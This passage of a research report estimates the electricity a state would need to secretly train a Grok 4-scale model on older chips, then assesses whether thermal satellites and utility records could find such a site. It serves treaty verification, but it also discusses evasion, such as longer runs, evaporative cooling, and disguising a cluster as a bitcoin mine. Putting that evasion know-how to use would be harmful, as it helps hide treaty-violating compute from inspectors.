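4. The site therefore needs 167,000 × 1.56 kilowatts, or about 260 MW.

The 260 MW figure is a maximum, because data sheets list the most that a server can draw. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPU servers average 75% of that maximum during training, which gives an average draw of 195 MW. Builders have to size the transformers and cooling plant for the full 260 MW, but outside instruments would measure the actual draw.

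### The same run on older chips

A mature-node chip needs its own server and network, but the chip is hypothetical, so nobody has published power figures for such a server. The simplest assumption is that the power used by the other equipment scales with the chip's power. An H100 server uses about 0.86 watts on other equipment for every watt that goes to the accelerators. At that ratio, a 300-watt chip like the P100 or V100 accounts for 557 watts of IT power and 669 watts of facility power.

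The table applies this to a newly designed chip and to three chips that Nvidia sold in the 2010s. For the new chip, it assumes 300 watts and uses low, central and high estimates of efficiency. The K80 row is for a whole card drawing 300 watts, with the peak speed that Cottier and colleagues list, 8 trillion FLOP/s.

| Chip | Electricity per operation, H100 = 1 | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Facility capacity | Average draw |
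|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 170,000 | 0.26 GW | 0.20 GW |
| New design, low estimate (12nm or 14nm) | 2 | 790,000 | 0.53 GW | 0.39 GW |
| Nvidia V100 (12nm) | 3.4 | 1.3 million | 0.88 GW | 0.66 GW |
| New design, central estimate (28nm, or a mediocre 14nm or 16nm chip) | 5 | 2.0 million | 1.3 GW | 1.0 GW |
| New design, high estimate (28nm) | 10 | 3.9 million | 2.6 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Nvidia P100 (16nm) | 20 | 7.9 million | 5.3 GW | 3.9 GW |
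| Nvidia K80 (28nm) | about 50 | 21 million cards | 14 GW | 10 GW |

A cluster of sensibly designed new 28nm chips would need about 1.4 to 2.8 GW, a tenth to a fifth of the 14 GW that a K80 cluster would need. That is still a lot of electricity, but a large state could supply it.

A real fab could also make that many chips. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips as large as the V100. If half worked, two million chips would take about 65,000 wafers, which a fab producing 10,000 wafers a month could make in six or seven months.

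The assumption about server power could be too high or too low. If the equipment around each V100 used only half as much power as the chip, the V100 cluster would need 0.7 GW instead of 0.88 GW. If the equipment around each 300-watt chip in the central case used 600 watts, as it does for an H100, the site would need 2.1 GW. The state's engineers could avoid most of that increase by attaching more chips to each server.

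The average draw is also uncertain. Cottier and colleagues use 75% of rated power for GPUs but 43% for Google's TPUs, which are closer to what a state would design today. At 43%, the central case would average less than 0.6 GW. The difference may partly reflect how cautiously each company sets its power ratings, so 75% is the safer figure for a chip whose power draw nobody has measured.

### How well the method fits real clusters

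Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, is a better test of the method than the usual figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, which comes from the same Nvidia data sheet the method uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Colossus with 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and a power requirement of about 300 MW. The method predicts 312 MW. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) also gives about 300 MW but counts roughly 30,000 newer GB200 chips on top of the 200,000. If the 300 MW covers those as well, the method somewhat overestimates the site's power.

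Smaller clusters give similar results. *Power & grid demand* lists one with 10,000 H100s at 15 MW, another with 8,192 at 12 MW, and a Finnish one with 8,000 at 11 MW. That is 1.4 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, compared with 1.56 in the calculation. This agreement gives the calculation only limited support, because Epoch estimates many of the power figures in its database in much the same way, from the number and type of chips.

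Grok 4 is the most informative comparison because Epoch AI has estimated its chip time and energy as well as its FLOP. Epoch estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours (one H100 running for one hour) and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. This works out to 1.26 kilowatts per H100, close to the method's average of 1.17.

The number of chip-hours fits less well. At 35% utilisation, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 400 million H100-hours, not 246 million. Epoch's numbers imply that each H100 performed 565 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 57% of its 16-bit peak, which would be very good for such a large run. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The implied utilisation would then be between 29% and 57%. The estimate could also be off, because Epoch extrapolated the chip-hours from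 what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3.

The power per chip is fairly reliable, but the 35% may be too pessimistic for a skilled team. If the state's engineers reached 57%, the central case would fall from 1.3 GW to 0.8 GW, though they would probably need 8-bit arithmetic, good memory or very good software.

### A patient state needs much less power

A training run can last longer than 100 days. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that future runs will last between two and nine months. A state could take a year, which would cut the number of chips and the power needed by a factor of 3.65.

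| Central case, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Facility capacity |
|---|---|
| 100 days, 35% utilisation | 1.3 GW |
| Nine months | 0.48 GW |
| One year | 0.36 GW |
| Two years | 0.18 GW |
| 100 days, 20% utilisation | 2.3 GW |
| 100 days, 50% utilisation | 0.92 GW |
| 100 days, with 100 watts more network equipment per chip | 1.55 GW |
| One year, 50% utilisation | 0.25 GW |

The last row weakens the claim that older chips would give a secret site away. With a year and good software, the state could complete a Grok 4-sized run on central-estimate chips with about the same power capacity as a 100-day run on H100s in the earlier calculation. With the low-estimate chips, the same approach would need only about 100 MW. A longer run and good software can make up for most of the efficiency penalty, at least in the power a site draws at any one moment.

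A company has good reason to avoid long training runs. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold each year, so a model that takes two years to train is likely to be outdated before it's finished. This is less of a problem for a state secretly breaking a treaty, because its rivals have agreed to stop, so even an outdated model could give it a lead.

Halving the power load would double the length of the run, and so the time during which a satellite could pass over the site, an employee could talk, or an inspector could ask about a substation. The whole project would take longer than the final run, because developers also carry out experiments and train smaller models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, a cluster that could complete the final run in 100 days would be busy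 for 220 days, and one that needed a year would be busy for more than two years. A state that copied published methods could skip some of the experiments.

Some proposed treaties would also make slow runs harder by limiting cluster speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the proposal by Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's. If these refer to peak speed, the 100-day cluster would exceed both, at 1.7 × 10²⁰. A one-year cluster running at 50% utilisation would have a peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁹, which is above the first ceiling but below the second. A cluster that stayed under the first would need more than three years. A speed limit wouldn't help inspectors find the site, but if they did find it, they wouldn't have to prove how long it had been running.

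### The cost of connecting millions of chips

Power per chip also doesn't account for the time that chips in a run on two million weak chips spend waiting for data. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and the more chips there are, the less arithmetic each one does between exchanges. Unless the network gets faster too, they spend more of their time waiting.

The extra switches themselves should add fairly little. Data-center networks have layers of switches, and each additional layer multiplies the number of chips the network can connect. In the Nvidia reference design that Cottier and colleagues use, clusters of 4,096 chips or more need a third layer, which raises the network's share of the hardware cost only from 19% to 20%. The central case has about 12 times as many chips as the H100 cluster, so it might need one more layer. A generous allowance of 100 extra watts per chip for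 that layer would raise the site's capacity by 18%.

Chip failures could do more damage. The BLOOM training run had one or two a week among its 384 A100s. At the same rate, two million chips would produce a failure every one to two minutes. If each failure stopped the whole run, the cluster would hardly get any work done, so it would need software that isolates broken chips and lets the rest continue. The 170,000 H100s would have a failure every 12 to 23 minutes at that rate, and frontier developers have learned to manage clusters of that size. Nobody has shown publicly that a single run can use two million chips, which is the main reason to consider the 20% row in the table. That row puts the central case at 2.3 GW.

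A slower run also makes this easier because it needs fewer chips. Over a year at 50% utilisation, the central case needs fewer than 400,000 chips, about twice as many as in Colossus.

### Comparison with data centers, power stations and cities

In November 2026 the largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power. The next two were Colossus 2, at 946 MW, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, at 824 MW. The central 100-day case needs about 1.1 GW of IT power, so the state would have to secretly build a data center slightly larger than the largest one known. The high estimate is twice New Carlisle's IT power. The low estimate, 440 MW, is close to the IT power of the fifth-largest site on the list, the 473 MW Nusajaya data center in Malaysia.

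The state would get much less computing from that electricity than the companies do. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 15 days.

There is a precedent for a big cluster of mature-node chips, but it is far smaller. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s and was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its peak speed was about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. (A footnote gives ten times that, which must be an error, since the chip count and the comparison with Colossus both imply the lower number.) At 35% utilisation, Summit would have needed about 200 days for a run the size of GPT-4's and 13 years for one the size of Grok 4's. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would take 48 Summits.

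The central case of 1.3 GW is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. The ten largest power stations in the United States have capacities between 3 and 7 GW, so any one of them could supply it. Epoch compares a site of just over 1 GW to San Diego and gives New York City's peak demand as 11 GW. Even a state with a huge electricity system would notice a new load on that scale in its own planning, though outsiders might not.

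Sites of this size are quickly becoming less unusual. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the largest site would pass 2 GW of IT power in the second half of 2027, and a 1.1 GW site would no longer stand out for its size alone. A treaty that stopped the largest training runs would presumably slow this growth and keep a new gigawatt site conspicuous.

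The amount of training that a gigawatt can support is rising even faster than the sites are growing. Epoch AI estimated that a 1 GW campus in 2030 could support a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. A 1 GW site using the chips assumed in the central estimate could complete about 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months, a tenth as much. A state would therefore need several gigawatts within a few years to keep up with an advancing frontier, but not if it only wanted to match Grok 4.

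### Other sizes of run

The next table gives the facility capacity for each size of run, assuming 100 days, 35% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 throughout.

| Run | FLOP | H100 | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposed treaty limit | 10²⁴ | 0.5 MW | 1.1 MW | 2.6 MW | 5.3 MW |
| Next strictest limit | 10²⁵ | 5 MW | 11 MW | 26 MW | 53 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 MW | 22 MW | 55 MW | 110 MW |
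| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 260 MW | 530 MW | 1,300 MW | 2,600 MW |
| Highest proposed treaty limit | 10²⁷ | 520 MW | 1,050 MW | 2,600 MW | 5,300 MW |
| Assumed 2026 frontier run | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1,000 MW | 2,100 MW | 5,300 MW | 10,500 MW |

The power needed depends much more on the size of the run than on the quality of the chip. The high estimate gives five times the power of the low one, while the assumed 2026 run needs 2,000 times as much power as a run at the strictest treaty limit.

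The central estimate for the 2026 run on mature-node chips is 5.3 GW, about half of New York City's peak demand. Even if the run lasted a full year at 50% utilisation, the site would need about 1 GW. A state using these chips therefore seems unlikely to keep pace with the frontier from a single hidden building.

The claim looks much weaker for smaller runs. On central-estimate chips, GPT-4's run would need 55 MW over 100 days, not much more than the 35 MW that Cottier and colleagues estimate for the cluster that trained Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023. Spread over a year, GPT-4's run would need 15 MW. Even on high-estimate chips, a run just above the strictest treaty limit would need about 5 MW over 100 days, less than the load of 5,000 H100s.

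## What thermal satellite images can and cannot detect

On central-estimate chips, repeating GPT-4's training run in 100 days would take 55 MW, all of which the site would give off as heat, day and night. A satellite's thermal camera records infrared radiation from surfaces, but most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, so the camera can't measure it directly. Whether the site shows up in a thermal image depends on which surfaces the escaping heat warms, and by how much.

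### Surface temperature and heat output

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer one gives off more. The power per square metre is ε × σ × T⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off at the same temperature. A perfect emitter at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, and each extra degree adds about 6 watts. Software uses this relation to convert the radiation reaching the camera into an apparent temperature.

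Converting the measured radiation to a temperature requires the surface's emissivity, which the analyst usually has to assume. Most non-metallic surfaces have values between 0.85 and 1. Zhang and von Hippel calculated in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000) that a 1.3% difference in emissivity between a roof and its surroundings looks the same as a 1°C difference in temperature. Bare metal emits so poorly that a warm metal roof can look cold.

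Thermal satellite images barely show the hot air blown out by a data center's fans. Thermal cameras work at wavelengths that pass through air, and a gas emits very little radiation at wavelengths it lets through. The plume from an evaporative cooling tower shows up only where it contains condensed droplets. Otherwise, the warm objects in the image are fan housings, radiator coils, tower outlets, transformers, roofs and any warm water the site discharges.

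### The satellites

Thermal images are much coarser than visible-light ones. Objects near room temperature radiate mostly at wavelengths about 20 times longer than visible light, so a thermal telescope at the same altitude needs an aperture about 20 times wider to resolve the same detail. Two of the instruments below are public and one is commercial.

| Instrument | Pixel width | When it passes over | Access | Size of an object 10°C warmer than its surroundings that warms one pixel by 1°C |
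|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Every 8 days between them, in mid-morning; some night images | Free, with a long archive | 1,000 m² |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours; doesn't cover the far north or south | Free | 490 m² |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Around noon and midnight, when a customer orders an image | Paid | 1.2 m² |

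The last column uses a rule from Zhang and von Hippel for objects smaller than a pixel. Such an object is detectable if its area times its temperature difference from its surroundings is at least the pixel's area times the smallest temperature rise the analyst can distinguish. The table sets that smallest rise at 1°C. The cameras can detect smaller differences, but ground temperature often varies naturally by more than that.

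SatVu, a British company, sells the sharpest thermal images on the open market. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, was launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to the European Space Agency, and the company then had no working satellite for more than two years. SatVu (2026) announced the launch of HotSat-2 on 30 March, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) dates the start of its commercial service to late June. The World Meteorological Organization's record *Satellite* lists HotSat-2 as operational in an orbit that crosses the equator at local noon and midnight. In April, SatVu (2026) said that HotSat-3 would follow later in the year, but there was no public sign of a launch by early December. One satellite can't watch many places often, so the company wants eight in order to return to each site quickly.

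*Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that the company Hydrosat is developing high-resolution thermal imaging for governments' intelligence missions. Intelligence services may have had similar images for decades. Zhang and von Hippel note that American KH-12 spy satellites reportedly resolve 10 centimetres in visible light, which would imply a thermal resolution of about 2 metres if the visible and thermal cameras share the same optics.

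### A 10 MW site and a 700 MW site in Landsat images

Suppose a 10 MW data center fills one hectare, the area of one Landsat pixel, and a 700 MW site covers 40 hectares. The smaller site gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as summer sunlight delivers at noon, and the larger gives off 1,750. The larger site produces 70 times as much heat, but it isn't 70 times as hot because the heat is spread over 40 times the area.

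A thousand watts per square metre would be easy to detect if it all left through the roof. In a light breeze, a surface loses roughly 20 watts per square metre for each degree by which it exceeds the air temperature, counting both radiation and contact with the air. The roof would settle about 50°C above the air. But the fans carry nearly all of the heat away, so the actual rise for the 10 MW site on a cool night is much smaller:

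1. A modern insulated roof passes about 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. With a difference of 20°C, that comes to 5 watts per square metre, which warms the roof by about 0.25°C.
2. To carry away 10 MW with air that warms by 12°C, the fans must move about 700 cubic metres of air per second. Cooling units of that capacity might cover 500 square metres. If their upper surfaces are 10°C warmer than the surroundings, they add 0.5°C to the average over the hectare.
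3. The pixel therefore looks about 0.75°C warmer than it would with the site switched off. If the site straddles four pixels equally, each warms by less than 0.2°C.

Under the same assumptions, the 700 MW site would show an average rise of about 1°C across 40 pixels. Forty slightly warm neighbouring pixels are much better evidence than a single warm pixel, which could be a pond or a car park. At HotSat-2's resolution, the cooling units of even the 10 MW site would fill about 40 pixels, each 10°C warmer than the surroundings.

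These figures could easily be off by a factor of three. A cheap metal shed with hot air under the roof would be far easier to detect than a well-insulated hall, and hiding the cooling units under a canopy would make a site harder to detect. Evaporative cooling would also help hide a small site from Landsat. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that large Russian reactor cooling towers remove about 0.3 MW per square metre of outlet, with the air leaving 14.5°C warmer than it entered. At that rate, removing 10 MW would take only 33 square metres of outlet, which would warm a Landsat pixel by 0.05°C unless the weather produced a long plume.

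A cooling pond would be much more conspicuous, since all the heat has to leave through its surface. Zhang and von Hippel calculate the area a pond needs from its water temperature and how readily its surface loses heat. Using values for the pond at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, they get 3.7 square kilometres per gigawatt of heat. At that rate, a 10 MW data center would need a 3.7-hectare pond, which would be between 5°C and 15°C warmer than a natural one. Landsat could detect that, even though it might miss the same 10 MW leaving through fans.

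Older chips make a site larger but not hotter. If a state's chips need five times as much electricity per operation, the site needs about five times as many cooling units, each at the same temperature. In a Landsat image, that could turn one doubtful pixel into a recognisable group. It makes little difference to detection by HotSat-2, which already shows even the small site's cooling units clearly.

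### Sun, wind, cloud and warm neighbours

By day, sunlight overwhelms a 1°C signal. A dark roof that absorbs 80% of the noon sun takes in 500 watts per square metre more than a pale roof that absorbs 30%. If a roof loses 20 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, the dark roof ends up 25°C hotter than the pale one, whatever is underneath. Reflected sunlight also affects HotSat-2's noon images, because its camera uses mid-wave infrared. At those wavelengths, which are shorter than Landsat's, the sunlight reflected from a roof can be as strong as the roof's own emission.

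Night images avoid both problems, especially those taken in the hours before dawn, when roofs and roads have lost most of the day's heat. Winter helps too, since the nights are longer and more heat flows through a roof when it's cold outside. But winter adds false signals, because people heat their homes and offices.

Scher and Thiergart suggested looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. ECOSTRESS passes overhead at different hours, so its images could be used to check for this. The signal would have to come from the cooling equipment, because a data center's roof warms in the sun and cools at night much like any other roof.

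If wind doubles the rate at which a roof loses heat, it halves the rise in the roof's temperature. Clouds are worse because they block the infrared radiation altogether. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather", which can't be true of an infrared camera above an overcast sky. The company's separate claim that it can see through smoke from a refinery fire is more plausible, since smoke particles are usually much smaller than cloud droplets.

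Ground temperature around a data center is poor evidence of what happens inside. Replacing a field with roofs and asphalt makes the land hotter in the sun even if the computers are never turned on, because the crops that cooled it by evaporating water are gone. Any comparison of temperatures before and after a data center opens has to separate this effect from the computers' heat, for example by checking how much the ground warmed around warehouses built on similar land.

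The computers also give off too little heat to warm a wide area much. If a 100 MW site spread all its heat evenly over the ground within 10 kilometres, each square metre would receive 0.3 watts, which would warm it by less than 0.02°C. If the heat were spread only within 1 kilometre, each square metre would receive 32 watts and warm by about 1.6°C, but the actual warming would be smaller because most of the warm air rises and blows away. A broad warm zone of several degrees around a data center would therefore point to changes in land use or an error in the comparison rather than waste heat.

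### What Landsat showed at nuclear sites

The best evidence on detection by thermal satellite comes from nuclear arms control. Zhang and von Hippel studied whether outsiders could check that a country had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Plutonium reactors release a lot of heat, and so do gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a hot gas through thousands of barriers. Zhang and von Hippel compared each plant's power use and building size with the satellites' sensitivity, then looked at images of known sites. The thermal images came from Landsat 5, which had 120-metre pixels.

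| Site | Estimated power | Size compared with a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth diffusion plant, Ohio | About 1,000 MW | Three buildings, each covering several pixels | Warm roofs visible |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | Up to 86 MW | One building, half a pixel wide | Not detected; possibly shut down |
| Almelo centrifuge plant, the Netherlands | About 2 to 7 MW | About one pixel | Not detected |
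| Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan | About 0.1 to 0.5 MW | 5% to 10% of a pixel | Judged too small to detect |

(For Almelo, the paper gives a total of 100 to 500 kilowatts, which matches its figures for Kahuta. The range in the table follows from the paper's own figures for Almelo's heat per square metre and floor area.)

Portsmouth's 1,000 MW is about the average power a cluster of central-estimate chips would draw to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. Even at that power, how clearly the roofs stood out depended on the weather. They were clear in March 1994 but much less so in February 1991, when a brisk wind was probably cooling them. The vapour plumes from the cooling towers were still visible in the 1991 image.

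A data center of the same power would probably have cooler roofs than Portsmouth. The gas inside a diffusion plant is typically above 70°C, and at Portsmouth the machinery was on the upper floor, right under the roof. A data center keeps its halls far cooler and sends the heat to dedicated equipment. Portsmouth therefore shows that Landsat can detect a gigawatt under favourable conditions, but a gigawatt data center might not look the same.

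Lanzhou is closer in scale to the 55 MW site for a GPT-4 run, but the reason for its missing signal is unknown. China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987, two years before the image, so the plant may have been cold. It may also have been running but gone undetected because its building was too narrow to fill a pixel. Zhang and von Hippel predicted that the next generation of public satellites, with pixels of 60 to 90 metres, would detect a plant like Lanzhou in most conditions if its roof leaked heat as Portsmouth's did. A state building a secret data center would have good reason to avoid such a roof.

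The Almelo plant is the closest match for a 10 MW data center, and Landsat 5 images showed no convincing signal there in July 1992. Zhang and von Hippel thought this was more likely because the roof was too cool to detect than because the plant was idle. They thought a more sensitive camera might detect the roof's heat, although wind would complicate the result. They warned that a signal from a single pixel would be far less convincing than the Portsmouth images.

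Reactors that discharge warm water are easier to detect. At Ozersk, a Russian plutonium and tritium complex, Landsat images show a plume in the lake up to 10°C warmer than the rest of the water in 1987 and up to 15°C warmer in 1993. But these reactors were far more powerful than a small data center. A shutdown of Israel's Dimona reactor, which produces around 70 MW of heat, has been judged difficult to verify with commercial satellites. Dimona has a cooling tower and no lake, and the tower may produce almost no plume in the dry desert air.

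*Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) studied Landsat images of Portsmouth in more detail. Bernstein concluded that, in clear weather and for most of the year, an analyst could very likely tell whether a large diffusion plant was running. An analyst might also notice that one building had shut down by comparing its roof with its neighbours', but his data couldn't settle that. He did not consider thermal imagery a robust tool on its own, "even for very large plants", partly because operators could take countermeasures. He thought it could still trigger an inspection or reduce the number of inspections a site needed.

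The two papers agree, but they aren't independent, because Bernstein supplied the Portsmouth images that Zhang and von Hippel used. Both deal mainly with plants whose locations were already known. In a companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, Zhang and von Hippel limit their conclusion to cases without "significant concealment efforts". The location of a secret data center would not be known in advance, and its operators would be making significant efforts to conceal it.

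### Confirming a suspected site

HotSat's pixels are about 30 times narrower than Landsat's, so an analyst who already knows a site's location can examine its individual parts. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers (refrigeration machines that supply cold water for cooling), transformers and electrical yards are separately visible, and the company says the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

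*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, points out that SatVu didn't name the mine. Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 MW, according to the article. The image was about two years old when SatVu published it as a picture of "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from HotSat-1, which stopped working in December 2023.

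The Rockdale image is good evidence that a sharp thermal image can distinguish running equipment from idle equipment at a very large site. It is weaker evidence for a 10 MW site, although the calculation above suggests that the cooling units there should be visible too. SatVu did not publish the mine's power draw when the image was taken, so nobody can use the image to work out how temperature relates to load. The mine's location was also already known, so the image does not show whether thermal imaging could find a hidden site.

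With HotSat-2's first images, analysts again began with known sites and asked whether they were running. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes images of energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, including a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. A group at Stanford University did the same for nuclear sites, combining HotSat-1 images with ordinary images and open-source research. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the work supported a judgement that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating.

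If a secret data center were disguised as a warehouse, a thermal image taken at night could show rows of hot cooling units and a transformer under load. That would rule out an ordinary warehouse, but the building could still be a cryptocurrency mine, a cold store or a lawful data center. The image would therefore justify a demand for an inspection without proving a violation. Repeated images could also show that the equipment runs through cold nights and holidays.

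### Searching for an unknown site

Each HotSat image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering a country of a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, would take 62,500 images. One satellite would need ten months to cover the country once, even if it delivered 200 usable images a day, which is a generous assumption. A 100-day training run could begin and end between two images of the same place.

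Someone also has to examine the images. Stanford HAI says that an analyst can review only about 100 square kilometres of imagery, while commercial satellites photograph millions every day. If that review takes a day, the same country would take 10,000 working days. Software has probably improved since that 2024 estimate and could rule out most of the empty land. It would still need reliable examples of disguised data centers, and analysts have few.

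Landsat covers the whole country for free but produces too many false alarms to be a practical way of finding small sites. A million square kilometres contains 100 million Landsat pixels. If one in 10,000 shows unexplained warmth similar to that expected from a 10 MW site, investigators would have 10,000 places to check for perhaps one data center. Averaging many night images would remove passing effects such as wind, but greenhouses, factories and sewage works stay warm all year. A gigawatt site is much easier to pick out because few other things stay warm over dozens of neighbouring pixels, and most of those already appear on maps.

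These numbers weaken the claim by Wasil and colleagues that infrared is "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. A small site is easy to miss even if the state makes no effort to hide its heat. A state that does try can't get rid of the heat, but it can choose which surfaces the heat warms. The paper's table of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping heat into a large body of water.

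Infrared is more promising once other evidence has narrowed the search. If grid maps, construction images or informants point to 200 suspicious buildings in a country, a satellite like HotSat-2 could photograph all of them within weeks, given clear nights. The thermal images would then let analysts remove idle buildings from the list, a useful but more limited task than finding hidden data centers from scratch.

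### Estimating the load

A thermal image alone can't show how many megawatts a site uses, because the heat its fans remove depends on the volume of air they move as well as the air's temperature rise. Moving 700 cubic metres per second with a rise of 12°C removes about 10 MW, while half that airflow at the same rise removes 5 MW. Many modern fans change speed with the load, so the equipment can have much the same temperature at 5 MW as at 10 MW.

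Estimating heat output from the roof's temperature is even less reliable. In the 10 MW example, the roof's signal was only 0.25°C, and a 1.3% error in emissivity produces a false signal four times as large. An analyst would also have to know the wind speed at the roof and how well the roof is insulated.

Ordinary satellite images give better power estimates than thermal ones because an analyst can count the cooling units and look up their capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases its power estimate for xAI's site on satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly uses ordinary satellite images to follow the growth of the first Colossus and of a data center in the United Arab Emirates.

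Thermal images could improve estimates of a site's power use by showing how many of its cooling units are running. If an analyst counts 50 units that can each remove 0.3 MW of heat, the site can remove up to 15 MW. If only 30 are warm on several nights, the load is probably below 9 MW. It could be well below that because operators often run spare units at part load, so 9 MW is a rough upper limit on the site's power use on those nights.

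## Utility records and measurements on the grid

The utility that supplies a 55 MW site will know about it, even if satellites miss it. The utility has to agree to the connection, build or extend a substation, read the meter, and keep the grid steady while the load runs. These steps leave evidence over several years, nearly all of it in records that belong to the utility or the grid operator. A site with its own generators avoids most of these steps.

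### The connection and the hardware it needs

Before connecting a large customer, the utility checks that its lines and transformers can carry the new load. The grid operator checks that the wider system stays stable if the load suddenly disappears. The size that triggers special treatment varies by location. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, defines a large load as 75 MW or more, according to *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025). *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Australia's rules on how big electronic loads must behave during grid faults have applied above 30 MW since November 2026.

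A cluster of central-estimate chips that repeated GPT-4's training run in 100 days would exceed the Australian threshold but not the Texan one. If the state took a year over the run, the site would need 15 MW, which is below both thresholds. It would still need a connection from its local distribution company, but a national body might never see the paperwork.

The power a three-phase line carries is √3 × V × I, where V is the voltage and I is the current. At 11 kilovolts, a common voltage for local cables, 55 MW would need 2,900 amps, several times what one cable can carry. At 110 kilovolts, it needs only 290 amps. A 55 MW site therefore takes high-voltage power and has its own substation. The connections below are rules of thumb based on the same formula.

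| Run on mature-node chips | Facility power | Likely connection | Who has a record of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, high estimate | 5 MW | One 11 kV cable from an existing substation | Local distribution company |
| GPT-4's run over a year, central estimate | 15 MW | Two or three 11 kV cables | Local distribution company |
| GPT-4's run in 100 days, central estimate | 55 MW | Its own substation on a 110 kV line | Distribution company and regional grid operator |
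| Grok 4's run in 100 days, central estimate | 1,300 MW | Two or more lines at around 400 kV | National grid operator, power stations and government planners |

The bigger applications also contain a technical description of the site, and grid operators now ask for a computer model of how the load will respond to a fault. In practice, this may not make it harder to pass off a data center as something else, because operators may not check the model against how the finished site behaves. In a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, Cheerla, an independent researcher, reviewed 160 documents and found no such check in the operator procedures he examined. A state that described its cluster as a chemical works might therefore only have to fool the people reading the application.

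### A flat load and its many lookalikes

Once the site is running, its meter typically records electricity consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. A training cluster's consumption barely changes between day and night or between weekdays and weekends until the run ends, whereas an office building's consumption rises in the morning and drops at night.

Many other customers have the same profile. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip fabs, paper mills, chemical plants and telephone exchanges, besides the cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated buildings already mentioned. They also cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first range was probably too low because their data missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten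 also cite the US Energy Information Administration, which in 2024 identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

Those counts are old for such a fast-growing industry, and a newer figure covers only Texas. In conference slides published by NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, ERCOT listed 5,728 MW of large loads in operation and another 17,181 MW approved at some stage. The list omits loads that never went through ERCOT's large-load process. If every operating site on it met the 75 MW definition, there could be at most 76. An inspector could visit 76 sites in a few months, but visiting every flat load above 1 MW would take far longer because loads of that size include some hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

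Inspectors with the records could check for physical output as well as load shape, because most sites with big, flat loads make something. An aluminium smelter uses roughly 14 MWh per tonne of metal, so one drawing 55 MW all year should ship about 34,000 tonnes and receive about twice that weight of alumina by train or lorry. A smelter with no deliveries would be very suspicious. So would a 55 MW cold store, because it would be far larger than almost any real one.

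Bitcoin mines are a much better disguise. They occupy the same kind of building, use similar fans and transformers, and ship no products. Many shut down when electricity prices spike. A training cluster would lose time by doing the same, but a patient state could accept losing a few hours a month. Meter data can identify unexplained flat loads, but someone then has to go inside the buildings to see what is using the power.

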